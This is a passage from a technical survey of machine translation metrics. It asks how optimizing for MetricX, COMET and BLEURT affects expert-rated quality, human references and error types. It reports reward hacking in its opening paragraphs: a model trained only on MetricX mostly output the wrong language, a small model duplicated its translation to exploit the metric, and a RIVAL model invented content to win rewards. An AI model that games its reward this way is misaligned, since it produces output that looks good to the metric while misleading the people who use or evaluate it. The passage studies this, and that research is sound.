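The reinforcement-learning gains above came from rewards that used a reference or combined several signals. A QE metric alone can fail badly. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual language model, with MetricX-24 as the only reward and no reference translations. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%.

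MetricX barely penalized output in the wrong language. In one English–Chinese example, it gave an error score of 0.66 to an English paraphrase of the source, and 3.70 to a Chinese translation with invented additions. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched perfectly. Training amplifies systematic faults like these in a metric.

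The team then gave the worst possible reward to any output in the wrong language and added a reward for matching the words of the source, which discourages omissions and additions. Native speakers from a university lab compared the resulting model with the original LLaMAX3. They did not use MQM, and the paper does not describe them as professional translators.

| Language pair | New model better | No difference | Original better |
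|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The repaired reward produced translations that people preferred, at least in these two pairs. Liu and colleagues also used this reward in a simpler method that trained the model to imitate the best of 32 samples. On average, xCOMET rose by 2.3 points with imitation and 6.4 with reinforcement learning, while spBLEU, a version of the lexical metric BLEU, rose by 1.6 and 2.2. Reinforcement learning's lead was much smaller on spBLEU. The native speakers did not rate the imitation version, so it is unclear which metric better reflects the difference in quality between the two methods.

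No expert ratings exist for translations produced with another recent method, *RIVAL*. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their first reward model had learned to prefer translations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to those of a weaker system. The translation model began to invent content that earned high rewards, so they repeatedly retrained the reward model on the translation model's latest outputs. They report that this improved the translations, but the scores came from GPT-4o and automatic metrics. Three volunteers rated some of the output, but only to check whether GPT-4o agreed with people. Because the reward model had learned to prefer GPT-4o's translations, GPT-4o's scores may partly reflect how closely the trained model had come to resemble it.

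## Which errors did optimization remove, and which did it add?

Optimization can reduce one kind of error while adding another, which MQM's error categories show but its total score does not. In the early BLEURT experiments, optimization reduced errors of both meaning and style. When researchers later used single metrics to choose among a large language model's translations, accuracy usually got worse.

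### The early gains included accuracy

Freitag and colleagues counted major errors in beam search output and in MBR output selected with BLEURT v0.2, leaving out categories with similar counts for both.

| Major errors | English–German, beam search | English–German, MBR | German–English, beam search | German–English, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 | 7 | 6 |
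| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 | 33 | 23 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In translation into German, MBR decoding removed 96 major errors in these categories, more than half of them terms that did not fit the context. Beam search probably makes this mistake often because it favors the most common translation of a word. Omissions fell by 61% and mistranslations by 17%, but from German into English mistranslations fell by 30%. Optimizing for BLEURT therefore also made the translations more accurate.

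The experiments that compared four ranking methods had more varied results. The raters found no critical errors in the German translations.

| Ranking method | German, major | Russian, major | Russian, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 139 | 239 | 49 |
| COMET-QE alone | 204 | 254 | 80 |
| MBR with COMET | 161 | 182 | 40 |
| Tuned mixture of QE metrics | 109 | 141 | 45 |
| Tuned mixture, then MBR | 138 | 134 | 45 |

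The two tuned methods roughly halved the number of wrong word choices in translations into Russian, with almost no increase in other kinds of error. They removed about 100 major errors but only four critical ones. COMET-QE alone added 31 critical errors.

When translating into German, the tuned methods made far fewer register errors, such as using the informal *du* where the text requires the formal *Sie*, but more wrong word choices. Only the first tuned method made clearly fewer major errors.

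### Gemini's translations lost accuracy

For the Gemini translations, Kovacs and colleagues report that selecting with a single metric generally improved fluency in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text). It also reduced errors of style, terminology and locale convention, but lowered accuracy in most language pairs. Their results by type of text are less regular. The table gives the MQM error points for greedy decoding, then for MetricX decoding.

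| Text | Accuracy | Fluency | Style, terminology and locale |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.65 → 1.63 | 0.38 → 1.33 | 0.92 → 0.51 |
| English–German user reviews | 2.32 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.37 | 0.77 → 2.04 |
| English–German Mastodon posts | 0.54 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.31 |
| English–German speech | 1.77 → 2.44 | 1.21 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.45 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.03 → 3.21 | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
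| Chinese–English user reviews | 1.23 → 2.36 | 0.51 → 0.22 | 0.54 → 0.35 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.38 → 2.19 | 0.20 → 0.29 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

MetricX decoding made accuracy worse in six of the seven types of text and improved fluency in only three. Across all five single metrics tested on these texts, accuracy got worse in 27 of 35 comparisons and better in seven. The German speech transcripts and the Chinese user reviews were the only texts in which fluency improved with every metric.

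The loss of accuracy is therefore the more consistent finding, except in German user reviews, where optimizing for any of the five metrics reduced accuracy errors. These subsets are so small that a few major errors could change a result, so the exception may not mean much.

### How "not yet" became "not in stock"

Kovacs and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with a sentence from a customer's account of a purchase. The customer had just called to ask whether an item had shipped. The Chinese sentence means roughly that the seller said it had not, but that it could go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock.

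The table compares this translation with three others. Lower is better in the first three columns of numbers, and higher is better in the last three.

| Translation | MQM | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding: "said not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Choice of MetricX and XCOMET-XXL: not in stock | 11 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
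| Choice of MetricX-QE: "hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Choice of CometKiwi23-XXL: "not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The wrong translation received the best MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scores of the four, even though both metrics compared it with a human reference. The four XCOMET-XXL scores were almost identical, and the wrong translation ranked first by 0.001. MetricX-QE, which compares the translation with the source, scored it worse than the greedy output, but by only 0.06 points, while the rater's scores differed by 10 points on the same scale.

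COMET22 also gave the wrong translation a low score. But it gave the same score to a translation in which the rater found no errors, so the mistake may not have affected the score.

Kovacs and colleagues describe the wrong translation as fluent but inaccurate, yet the rater gave it one point for fluency errors, the same as the greedy translation. The wrong translation is more complete than the greedy one, "Not yet", which leaves the reader to work out what hasn't happened. The two error-free translations also give a full answer. In this example, MetricX seems to have given higher scores to full statements, whether or not they were correct.

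The missing context made the error harder to detect. The rater saw the customer's question, but the system translated and scored each segment separately. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a similar case. A sentence asks someone to take "it" along, and only the context shows that "it" is a purse. People gave the translation a low score, but the automatic metrics penalized it much less.

### When many candidates share an error

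MBR decoding with the version of MetricX in this study does not use the source text. If most samples contain the same mistake, a candidate that repeats it therefore agrees with most of the pseudo-references.

A simple model shows when the mistake wins. Suppose that a share $p$ of the samples contains the error, and that the metric subtracts a penalty $d$ whenever a candidate and a pseudo-reference disagree about that detail. The candidate with the error then loses $(1-p)d$ on average, and the correct candidate loses $pd$. If the metric also gives the wrong candidate a small bonus $f$ for its wording, the wrong candidate wins when

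$$f > (1 - 2p)\,d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{f}{2d}.$$

Without a bonus, the majority's version wins, and making the metric more sensitive to the detail doesn't help because it also increases the penalty for the correct minority.

If the metric is insensitive to an error, a translation with that error can be selected even when the error is rare. With a wording bonus of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.20, the error must appear in more than 45% of the samples for this to happen. With a penalty of 0.04, the threshold falls to 25%. This could explain why COMET sometimes selected a wrong number when most of the samples had the right one.

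A metric that checks the source can correct a majority error, but only if it gives the source enough weight. Suppose such a metric subtracts $s$ from the wrong candidate's score for contradicting the source. The wrong candidate then wins if $f - s > (1-2p)d$. If 60% of samples share the error ($p = 0.6$), the bonus $f$ is 0.02 and the disagreement penalty $d$ is 0.20, then $s$ must exceed 0.06 for the correct translation to win.

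Including the source in a metric's input therefore doesn't guarantee that the metric will catch accuracy errors. The COMET models that Amrhein and Sennrich tested took the source as input and still selected translations with wrong numbers. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, tested metrics on 68 types of accuracy problem and recommended giving more weight to the source and less to word overlap with the reference. The follow-up, *ACES* (2023), found that metrics still made too little use of the source.

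### Numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich measured how little COMET penalizes a wrong number or name. In human translations, they changed a digit in a number or a letter in a name or ordinary noun, or replaced the whole number, name or noun. They scored each altered translation against the same 100 samples as before and recorded the average drop in score.

| Altered item | Scored against samples | Scored against human translations |
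|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

The second column comes from altered beam search output scored against two human translations. The gap remained, so poor pseudo-references cannot be its only cause.

These penalties are small enough that an ordinary difference in wording can outweigh a wrong number. When the team replaced one human translation with another, the score changed by about 0.11 on average, up or down. An earlier test had found that COMET usually scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. The metric is therefore somewhat sensitive to such errors, but when candidates also differ in other ways, the penalty is often too small to determine which one is chosen.

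Amrhein and Sennrich tried to reduce errors in numbers and names by retraining COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of such errors, roughly a tenth as many as the original examples. They scored how well the numbers in English–German MBR output matched the source, where 100 is a perfect match. The score rose from 89.1 to 90.2, still well below beam search at 95.7. The score for names, which they compared with a human translation, rose from 54.2 to 60.5, while beam search reached 70.0. They suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, which later training can't easily undo.

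Newer metrics still handle names poorly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) planted seven types of error in human reference translations and tested whether eight metrics detected them. Recent learned metrics, including XCOMET and MetricX, were more robust overall than older ones, but no metric detected the wrong names. These errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 possible pairs of nine translation systems. The test altered the references instead of the translations, so it does not directly measure the penalty for a mistranslated name. But a mismatch in either text should affect the score of a metric that compares the two.

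According to *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), which examined English–Korean translation, BLEU and COMET miss errors in names because a name is only a small part of a sentence. This does not fully explain COMET's misses, since its scores changed more than three times as much when ordinary nouns were altered as when names were.

The weakness may also have contributed to TranslateGemma's mistranslated names from Japanese into English. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* shows that the other error categories improved in that language pair. Training with rewards that barely penalize wrong names would produce this pattern. However, the report does not test whether the reward models failed to detect these errors, and the first stage of training could also have caused them.

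### Do learned metrics prefer fluency to accuracy?

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style. If so, learned metrics may score fluent translations higher than accurate ones. The German error counts fit this only partly, because optimizing for BLEURT also removed mistranslations and omissions.

A more direct test does not show that metrics generally favor fluency over accuracy. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) split the MQM scores of systems from the 2023 and 2024 WMT competitions into accuracy and fluency. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. MetricX-24 ranked the more accurate system higher in 64% of these pairs, COMET22 in 67% and the largest CometKiwi in 78%.

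The raters' total MQM scores favored the more accurate system even more often, in 86% of the pairs. The metrics may give fluency somewhat more weight than the raters do, but random errors in a metric would also pull its figure toward 50%. When Shayegh and colleagues rearranged the same translations into artificial systems that differed about as much in fluency as in accuracy, the gap between the raters and the metrics almost disappeared. The total MQM score favored accuracy in 74% of the disputed pairs, and the three metrics did so in 70% to 73%.

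They also compared translations of the same sentence that had equal fluency scores but different accuracy scores, and the reverse. One MQM point of accuracy errors changed the MetricX-24 score by 0.38, compared with 0.26 for one point of fluency errors. So, on average, a translation that improves by one point in fluency but worsens by one point in accuracy should get a worse MetricX-24 score.

The system that the translation company Unbabel entered in the 2024 WMT competition, which was optimized for COMET, shows the opposite pattern. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that the MQM ratings showed it to be strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency. Nobody rated a version without the optimization, so the weaker fluency may have had another cause.

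Flamich and colleagues argue that such a trade is almost unavoidable in very good systems. The German *Meine Lehrerin ist nett* says that a teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. They define $A(N)$ as the highest accuracy a system can reach while its output is at least as natural as $N$, and prove that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ increases. A poor system can improve in both accuracy and naturalness, but a system already at the limit usually has to lose some of one to gain more of the other. Flamich and colleagues count COMET and MetricX as accuracy metrics because they compare a translation with its source or a reference. Their theory predicts that optimizing too hard for such a metric will harm naturalness, but it does not explain why accuracy got worse in most of the Gemini comparisons.

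A narrower explanation that fits better is that metrics penalize most accuracy errors but miss certain kinds, and selection finds translations that contain those. An average penalty of 0.38 per point can include many errors that barely lower a translation's score. Among 128 candidates, one with such an error can win because its wording is slightly better, even if the metric generally weights accuracy more heavily than fluency.

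Recent tests show that these blind spots extend beyond names and numbers:

- *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that MetricX-24 performed best overall, but that metrics were least reliable on subtle differences in meaning.
- In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), a study of social media posts, 29% of the validation examples were poor translations that XCOMET rated highly. Errors involving cultural knowledge accounted for 47% of these, compared with 26% of the whole dataset. The most severe errors typically came from literal translation, so a taste for fluent English or Chinese cannot explain their high scores.
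- *Omnilingual MT* found that metrics usually agreed with people about obvious inventions and reversed meanings. They were poor at judging register and the relative importance of words.

If metrics mainly catch crude errors, they should become less useful as translation models stop making those errors. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) provides evidence of this. It used a checklist to test whether translated conversations achieved their purpose, and compared the results with scores from four automatic metrics, including CometKiwi. Within a single system's output, the correlation between checklist and metric scores fell sharply as the systems became more capable. Among the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that each metric placed in its top quarter, 10% to 12% still scored no more than 0.6 out of 1 on the checklist. In the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% scored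 at least 0.9. A developer who used one of these metrics to choose between such translations would often discard a good one.

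## How did optimized output compare with human translations?

In the early studies, professional translators made far fewer errors than any optimized system, as long as the human translation was sound. Freitag and colleagues had raters judge a human translation alongside the machine outputs in 2021 and again in 2023, when they compared sampling methods for MBR decoding. In the table, "MBR" is the MBR output with the fewest error points, and all BLEURT scores use a second human translation as the reference. Lower MQM scores and higher BLEURT scores are better.

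| Language pair | MQM: human | MQM: MBR | MQM: beam search | BLEURT: human | BLEURT: MBR | BLEURT: beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (2021) | 0.388 | 1.571 | 2.030 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 71.6 |
| English–German (2023) | 0.55 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 74.4 |
| English–Chinese (2023) | 1.86 | 3.61 | 4.77 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Chinese–English (2023) | 1.53 | 3.02 | 3.61 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 65.8 |

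The human translation had a quarter as many error points as the MBR output in the 2021 comparison and about half as many in the three later ones. The MBR output had a higher BLEURT score in all four comparisons.

MQM and BLEURT points are not convertible, but the human translation makes it possible to compare the gains. The following share expresses how far MBR decoding moved from beam search toward the human translation:

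$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{MBR} - \text{beam search}}{\text{human} - \text{beam search}}$$

At 100%, the MBR output would have drawn level with the translator. COMET20, in the last column, played no part in choosing the translations.

| Language pair | Experts | BLEURT | COMET20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (2021) | 28% | 138% | – |
| English–German (2023) | 40% | 247% | 390% |
| English–Chinese (2023) | 40% | 331% | 121% |
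| Chinese–English (2023) | 28% | 116% | 77% |

The largest percentages are unstable because their denominators are small. For instance, COMET20 scored the German human translation only one point above beam search. But every figure above 100% means the metric ranked the outputs in the wrong order. This happened with COMET20 in both language pairs from English, but not from Chinese into English.

Human translations also scored highest when Fernandes and colleagues compared ranking methods on an MQM scale with a maximum of 100. For translation into German, the human reference scored 97.04 and the best ranking method scored 96.20. For translation into Russian, the scores were 99.30 and 86.78, and the raters marked 16 errors in the reference and 190 in the best method's output.

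There is less evidence about models trained on a metric. Finkelstein and colleagues included no human translation in their MQM evaluation. Ramos and colleagues had two professionals score the output of xCOMET-trained models without marking errors, and both rated the human translation highest.

### Why is a human translation a harder test for a metric?

When BLEURT scores MBR output above beam search output, the experts also rate it higher, and they differ from BLEURT only on the size of the improvement. If a metric overrates all optimized output by a similar amount, comparing two optimized systems will not reveal it. Comparing optimized output with human translations can, because the human translations were not chosen for their BLEURT scores.

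The experts also favored the human translation by an unusually clear margin of 0.49 to 1.75 points per segment, far more than a few rating decisions could account for. A metric that ranks the optimized output above the human translation is therefore wrong.

Before optimization, BLEURT scored the human translation above beam search output in all four comparisons, whereas BLEU scored beam search higher in both English–German comparisons and in English–Chinese. Freitag and colleagues had cited this difference in arguing for MBR decoding with learned metrics, noting that BLEURT and COMET, like professional raters, typically rate human translations above machine output. Once translations were chosen by their BLEURT scores, BLEURT no longer scored the human translation higher, which was the behavior that had made it look trustworthy.

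### How much does the second reference distort the result?

The raters compared each translation with the source, but BLEURT compared it with another human translation. This puts the human translation at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with errors. Suppose each translation is a point in space, human translations $r_1$ and $r_2$ scatter independently around a center $c$ with total variance $\sigma^2$, and the metric simply rewards closeness. Then the expected squared distances are

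$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r_1 - r_2\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert c - r_2\rVert^2 = \sigma^2.$$

A translation at the center of the possible human translations is, on average, closer to a randomly chosen human translation than another human translation is. MBR decoding selects a translation near the center of the model's samples, which may differ from the center of the human translations. Its output could therefore score higher than an equally good human translation on metrics that compare it with a human reference.

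In the 2021 scores, BLEURT v0.2 rated the MBR output selected with that version as closer to each of the two German human translations than they were to each other. The MBR output scored 79.0 and 78.9 against the two translations, which scored 75.6 and 75.7 against each other. The gap was almost the same with either translation as the reference, so the choice of reference does not explain it. The MBR output shared less wording with the translations than they shared with each other, with BLEU scores of only about 25 against each, compared with 31 between the two.

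Centrality may partly explain why BLEURT scored the MBR output above the human translation, but BLEURT is meant to predict human quality ratings, and the raters found about four times as many error points in the MBR output. The 2020 version of COMET-QE, a reference-free metric, also scored the MBR output higher, so a metric can make this mistake without a second reference, but the 2021 version scored it slightly below the human translation.

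Errors in the scoring reference could also lower the score of a good human translation. Kim and colleagues tested this on two human translations from the 2024 WMT competition for English–German. They took 288 segments in which raters had found no errors in one translation and scored that translation against the other, which was also error-free in 73 segments but contained errors in 215. The average XCOMET score was 0.961 with the error-free references and 0.910 with the flawed ones. But the CometKiwi score, which does not use the reference, fell even further, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments themselves were therefore probably harder to translate or to score, and the flawed references need not have caused the drop in XCOMET. The lexical metric chrF did worse, as its correlation with the expert ratings fell from 0.14 to −0.16 when the reference contained errors. This test covers one language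 pair and one translation, but it gives no reason to attribute BLEURT's reversed rankings to bad references.

### A German–English reference with critical errors

Optimized output did beat the human translation from German into English. In the 2021 evaluation, the human translation had an error score of 0.447, worse than every machine output, including beam search at 0.345. Freitag and colleagues checked the ratings and confirmed that the translation contained critical errors, in line with WMT's own human evaluation. The gap between it and beam search equals only about 20 major errors over 1,000 segments, so a few careless passages can rank a professional translation last.

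Raters in the 2023 study judged the same human translation more favorably relative to the machine outputs. It scored 1.26, which was better than beam search (1.43) and three of the six MBR outputs but worse than the best MBR output (1.07). Freitag and colleagues concluded that comparing humans with machines requires high-quality human translations.

BLEURT ranked the best MBR output above this reference in both studies, and the experts agreed. This agreement is weak evidence that BLEURT is reliable, because it ranked MBR output above the human translation in all six comparisons. The experts agreed only in the two where the translation was known to be flawed.

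### Gemini's translations beat most of the references

Kovacs and colleagues had the human references rated along with Gemini's translations. The table shows the ensemble that averaged the ranks from varied metrics, including lexical ones.

| Output | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
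| Human reference | 2.52 | 2.42 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| Ensemble | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.27 |

Kovacs and colleagues write that greedy decoding and this ensemble beat the reference in all six language pairs. Their scores show this in only five, because the Chinese–English reference had slightly fewer error points than either. Across all pairs, the references were significantly worse than greedy decoding, but Hindi was the only pair where the difference was significant individually.

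Greedy decoding beat these references without any optimization. Selection with MetricX also beat them overall, with a score of 1.59, but did no better than greedy decoding. A study that compared MetricX selection only with the references would therefore have wrongly credited the metric, rather than the translation model, with the better result. The references did slightly better than the MetricX translations on accuracy (0.94 error points against 0.98) but worse on fluency, style, terminology and locale conventions.

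The results also depended on the type of text. The German reference did worse than greedy decoding on news (2.97 to 1.95) but better on user reviews (2.79 to 3.66). For translation from Chinese, the reference did worse on news but better on user reviews and manuals. Its deficit on news came mainly from fluency errors, which added 1.02 points to its score and 0.29 to greedy decoding's, while the two were almost equal on accuracy. These subsets are small, but they don't suggest that Gemini was uniformly better than the translators.

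### Poor references or human-level systems?

Kovacs and colleagues offered two explanations: the references were poor, or Gemini had reached human parity, meaning it translated as well as a professional. WMT's expert ratings help distinguish between these explanations. Kim and colleagues collected the MQM scores of human references in the competitions from 2022 to 2024. The ranks below count human translations as systems, and English–German had two human translations in both 2022 and 2024.

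| Year | Language pair | Human MQM | Best machine MQM | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 | 1 and 3 of 16 |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1 of 16 |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | English–German | 3.09 | 3.81 | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1 of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 4.86 | 2.10 | 12 of 16 |
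| 2024 | English–German | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 | 6 and 9 of 19 |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 0.55 | 0.12 | 8 of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 1.38 | 1.25 | 2 of 15 |

Gemini's German texts came from the 2023 competition, where the reference ranked first, well ahead of GPT-4, so a poor reference probably doesn't explain the German result. Gemini came out too late to compete that year and may have been better than the systems that did. But its lead over the reference was only 0.30 points and not significant, which supports rough parity at most.

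The Chinese–English reference is more puzzling because it ranked twelfth of 16 in the competition but ahead of all of Gemini's translations in the later study. Different raters alone could hardly cause such a reversal, so the two evaluations may have used different human translations.

For the African and Indian languages, the evidence for parity is weaker than it appears from the scores. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators have particular difficulty with detailed MQM marking and with low-resource languages. The raters also saw each of these segments in isolation, so if the translators had worked from whole articles, some of their sensible choices could have looked like errors. In Swahili, the reference had fewer accuracy errors than greedy decoding (0.48 points against 0.58) and scored worse overall mainly because of style, terminology and locale conventions (0.74 against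 0.31). The case for the machine is stronger in Hindi, where the reference had twice as many accuracy error points as the machine translation.

The 2024 WMT results are harder to explain by bad luck with one translator. Machine systems outscored the human translations in all three language pairs, and in two of them at least five systems did so. General-purpose language models had the best scores into Spanish (GPT-4) and from Japanese into Chinese (Claude 3.5). However, each comparison set one or two human translations against more than a dozen systems, and the best of many entries has an advantage. In the 2022 English–German results, the best machine system scored between two human translations of the same texts, so whether it had reached human parity depended on which translation it was compared with.

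Human reference translations also contain real mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, but they note that this range reflects annotation practice as much as quality. In the typical language pair, translators added unsupported content about 22 times per thousand segments. Across all pairs, raters considered about half of these additions major errors.

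Both explanations can therefore be true. Some references were poor, and by 2024 annotators marked no more errors in the best systems' output than in many professional translations commissioned for test sets. The systems still did not match a careful translator in every respect, as the lower fluency ratings in Popov and colleagues' evaluation showed.

As experts' preference for human translations shrinks, these translations become less useful for testing metrics. BLEURT's 2021 rankings were clearly wrong because the human translation was clearly better. But a metric that ranks a strong system above the 2024 English–German references may well be right, and only expert ratings of both can show whether it is.

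## How did the gap change as optimization grew stronger?

If selecting translations with a metric makes the metric overrate them, stronger selection should make it overrate them more. Testing this requires expert ratings of several versions of one system that differ only in how strongly the developer optimized them. The best evidence is a 2023 study in which Freitag and colleagues compared ways of sampling candidates for MBR decoding. For translation from English, the setting with the highest BLEURT score had the most errors of all the optimized outputs, although it still beat beam search.

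### More candidates, wider sampling, more training

A developer can optimize harder in several ways. They can enlarge the candidate pool so that there are more translations to select from, or keep the pool the same size and sample more widely to include less common wording. They can also run metric-reward training for more rounds, or use MBR decoding with a model whose training already used a metric.

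A simple model shows what to expect from larger pools. Suppose that each candidate's score is its real quality plus an independent error by the metric, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let $a_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner exceeds the average candidate by

$$\sqrt{2}\,a_n \text{ in score} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a_n}{\sqrt{2}} \text{ in real quality.}$$

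| Candidates | Gain in score | Real gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The gap and the real quality both grow with the pool of candidate translations, so a growing gap is expected from any imperfect metric and does not mean that the translations are getting worse. Quality falls only if something else happens. The metric may make rare but very large errors, which a larger pool is more likely to contain, or the change that gives the metric more choice may also lower the quality of the pool.

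Most MQM studies tested only one strength of optimization, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Freitag and colleagues (2021) had experts rate MBR output from pools of 1,000 samples, and Kovacs and colleagues used 128 samples throughout. Finkelstein and colleagues trained in several phases, but each phase that used metric-selected translations of web text started from a model that had not yet trained on such translations. The raters therefore did not evaluate output from a second round.

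### Temperature and epsilon sampling

When a translation model produces the next word (strictly, the next token), it assigns a probability $P(w)$ to every word $w$ in its vocabulary. Epsilon sampling draws the word with a probability proportional to

$$\begin{cases} P(w)^{1/\tau} & \text{if } P(w) \geq \epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ excludes words to which the model assigns a very low probability. A temperature $\tau$ of 1 preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining words. A higher temperature brings these probabilities closer together, so less likely words appear more often.

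In an invented example, the model chooses the verb in "The board ___ the decision to June". It gives "postponed" a probability of 0.60, "deferred" 0.20 and "moved" 0.05. Another 1,500 words, all unsuitable, have a probability of 0.0001 each. The table shows how often the sampler would choose each word.

| Word | No threshold, τ = 1 | No threshold, τ = 2 | ε = 0.02, τ = 1 | ε = 0.02, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
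| postponed | 60.0% | 4.7% | 70.6% | 53.6% |
| deferred | 20.0% | 2.7% | 23.5% | 30.9% |
| moved | 5.0% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| all others | 15.0% | 91.2% | 0% | 0% |

Without a threshold, a temperature of 2 would produce an unsuitable word nine times out of ten. With the threshold, the same temperature only makes the less likely of the three verbs more common. In the real experiments, English–German MBR output at a temperature of 2 scored about 45 on BLEURT with no threshold and 79.6 with a threshold of 0.02.

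Other ways of removing unlikely words are less exact. Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of words, such as the ten most probable, even when one word has almost all the probability. Nucleus sampling can keep too many words. In one example from Freitag and colleagues, it took almost 400 words to cover 90% of the probability, and many of them were very improbable.

In a few German–English translations in which raters had marked major errors, every error contained at least one token with a probability below 0.02. In one source sentence, a security service monitors a curfew. With top-k sampling, MBR decoding selected a translation in which a guard "keeps watch over the area", and with nucleus sampling the guard watched "the premises". Epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens below a probability threshold, kept both translations out of the pool, and the selected translation mentioned the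 curfew. These are selected examples, and a threshold can also exclude good translations that contain an unexpected word.

### Higher BLEURT scores, more errors

Freitag and colleagues trained models with 581 million parameters to translate between English and German and between English and Chinese. For each source sentence in newstest2021, they sampled 1,024 translations and used MBR decoding with BLEURT to choose one. Four to seven professional translators per direction rated the results with MQM.

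The team chose settings for each sampling method by their BLEURT scores on the English–German test set, then used the same settings in the other translation directions. Epsilon sampling with a temperature of 2 scored highest. The team also included it with a temperature of 1 to isolate the effect of temperature.

| Language pair | BLEURT: beam search | BLEURT: τ = 1 | BLEURT: τ = 2 | MQM: beam search | MQM: τ = 1 | MQM: τ = 2 |
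|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 74.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| English–Chinese | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 4.77 | 3.61 | 4.40 |
| German–English | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Chinese–English | 65.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 3.38 |

Raising the temperature improved the BLEURT score in three language pairs and barely changed it in the fourth. The experts found more errors in all four, and each increase was significant at the 0.001 level. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting" and suggest that the higher temperature exploited weaknesses in BLEURT.

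BLEURT and MQM points are not convertible, but we can calculate how many MQM points the translations gained over beam search for each BLEURT point they gained:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{MQM}_{\text{beam}} - \text{MQM}_{\text{MBR}}}{\text{BLEURT}_{\text{MBR}} - \text{BLEURT}_{\text{beam}}}$$

| Language pair | MQM gain, τ = 1 | MQM gain, τ = 2 | Share of gain lost | Rate, τ = 1 | Rate, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
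| English–German | 0.32 | 0.10 | 69% | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| English–Chinese | 1.16 | 0.37 | 68% | 0.219 | 0.053 |
| German–English | 0.36 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| Chinese–English | 0.59 | 0.23 | 61% | 0.134 | 0.053 |

At the higher temperature, the gain in expert scores shrank by between half and two-thirds, or slightly more. Each BLEURT point corresponded to about a quarter as much improvement in expert scores as at the lower temperature for translation from English, and about 40% as much for translation into English. If the English–German rate had stayed at 0.076 per BLEURT point, the error score at the higher temperature would have been 0.96 instead of 1.26.

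Some of the gain over beam search remained in every language pair. The significance tests compared each output with the temperature-1 output, so they don't show whether these remaining gains are reliable. The smallest gain, for English–German, was only 0.10 points.

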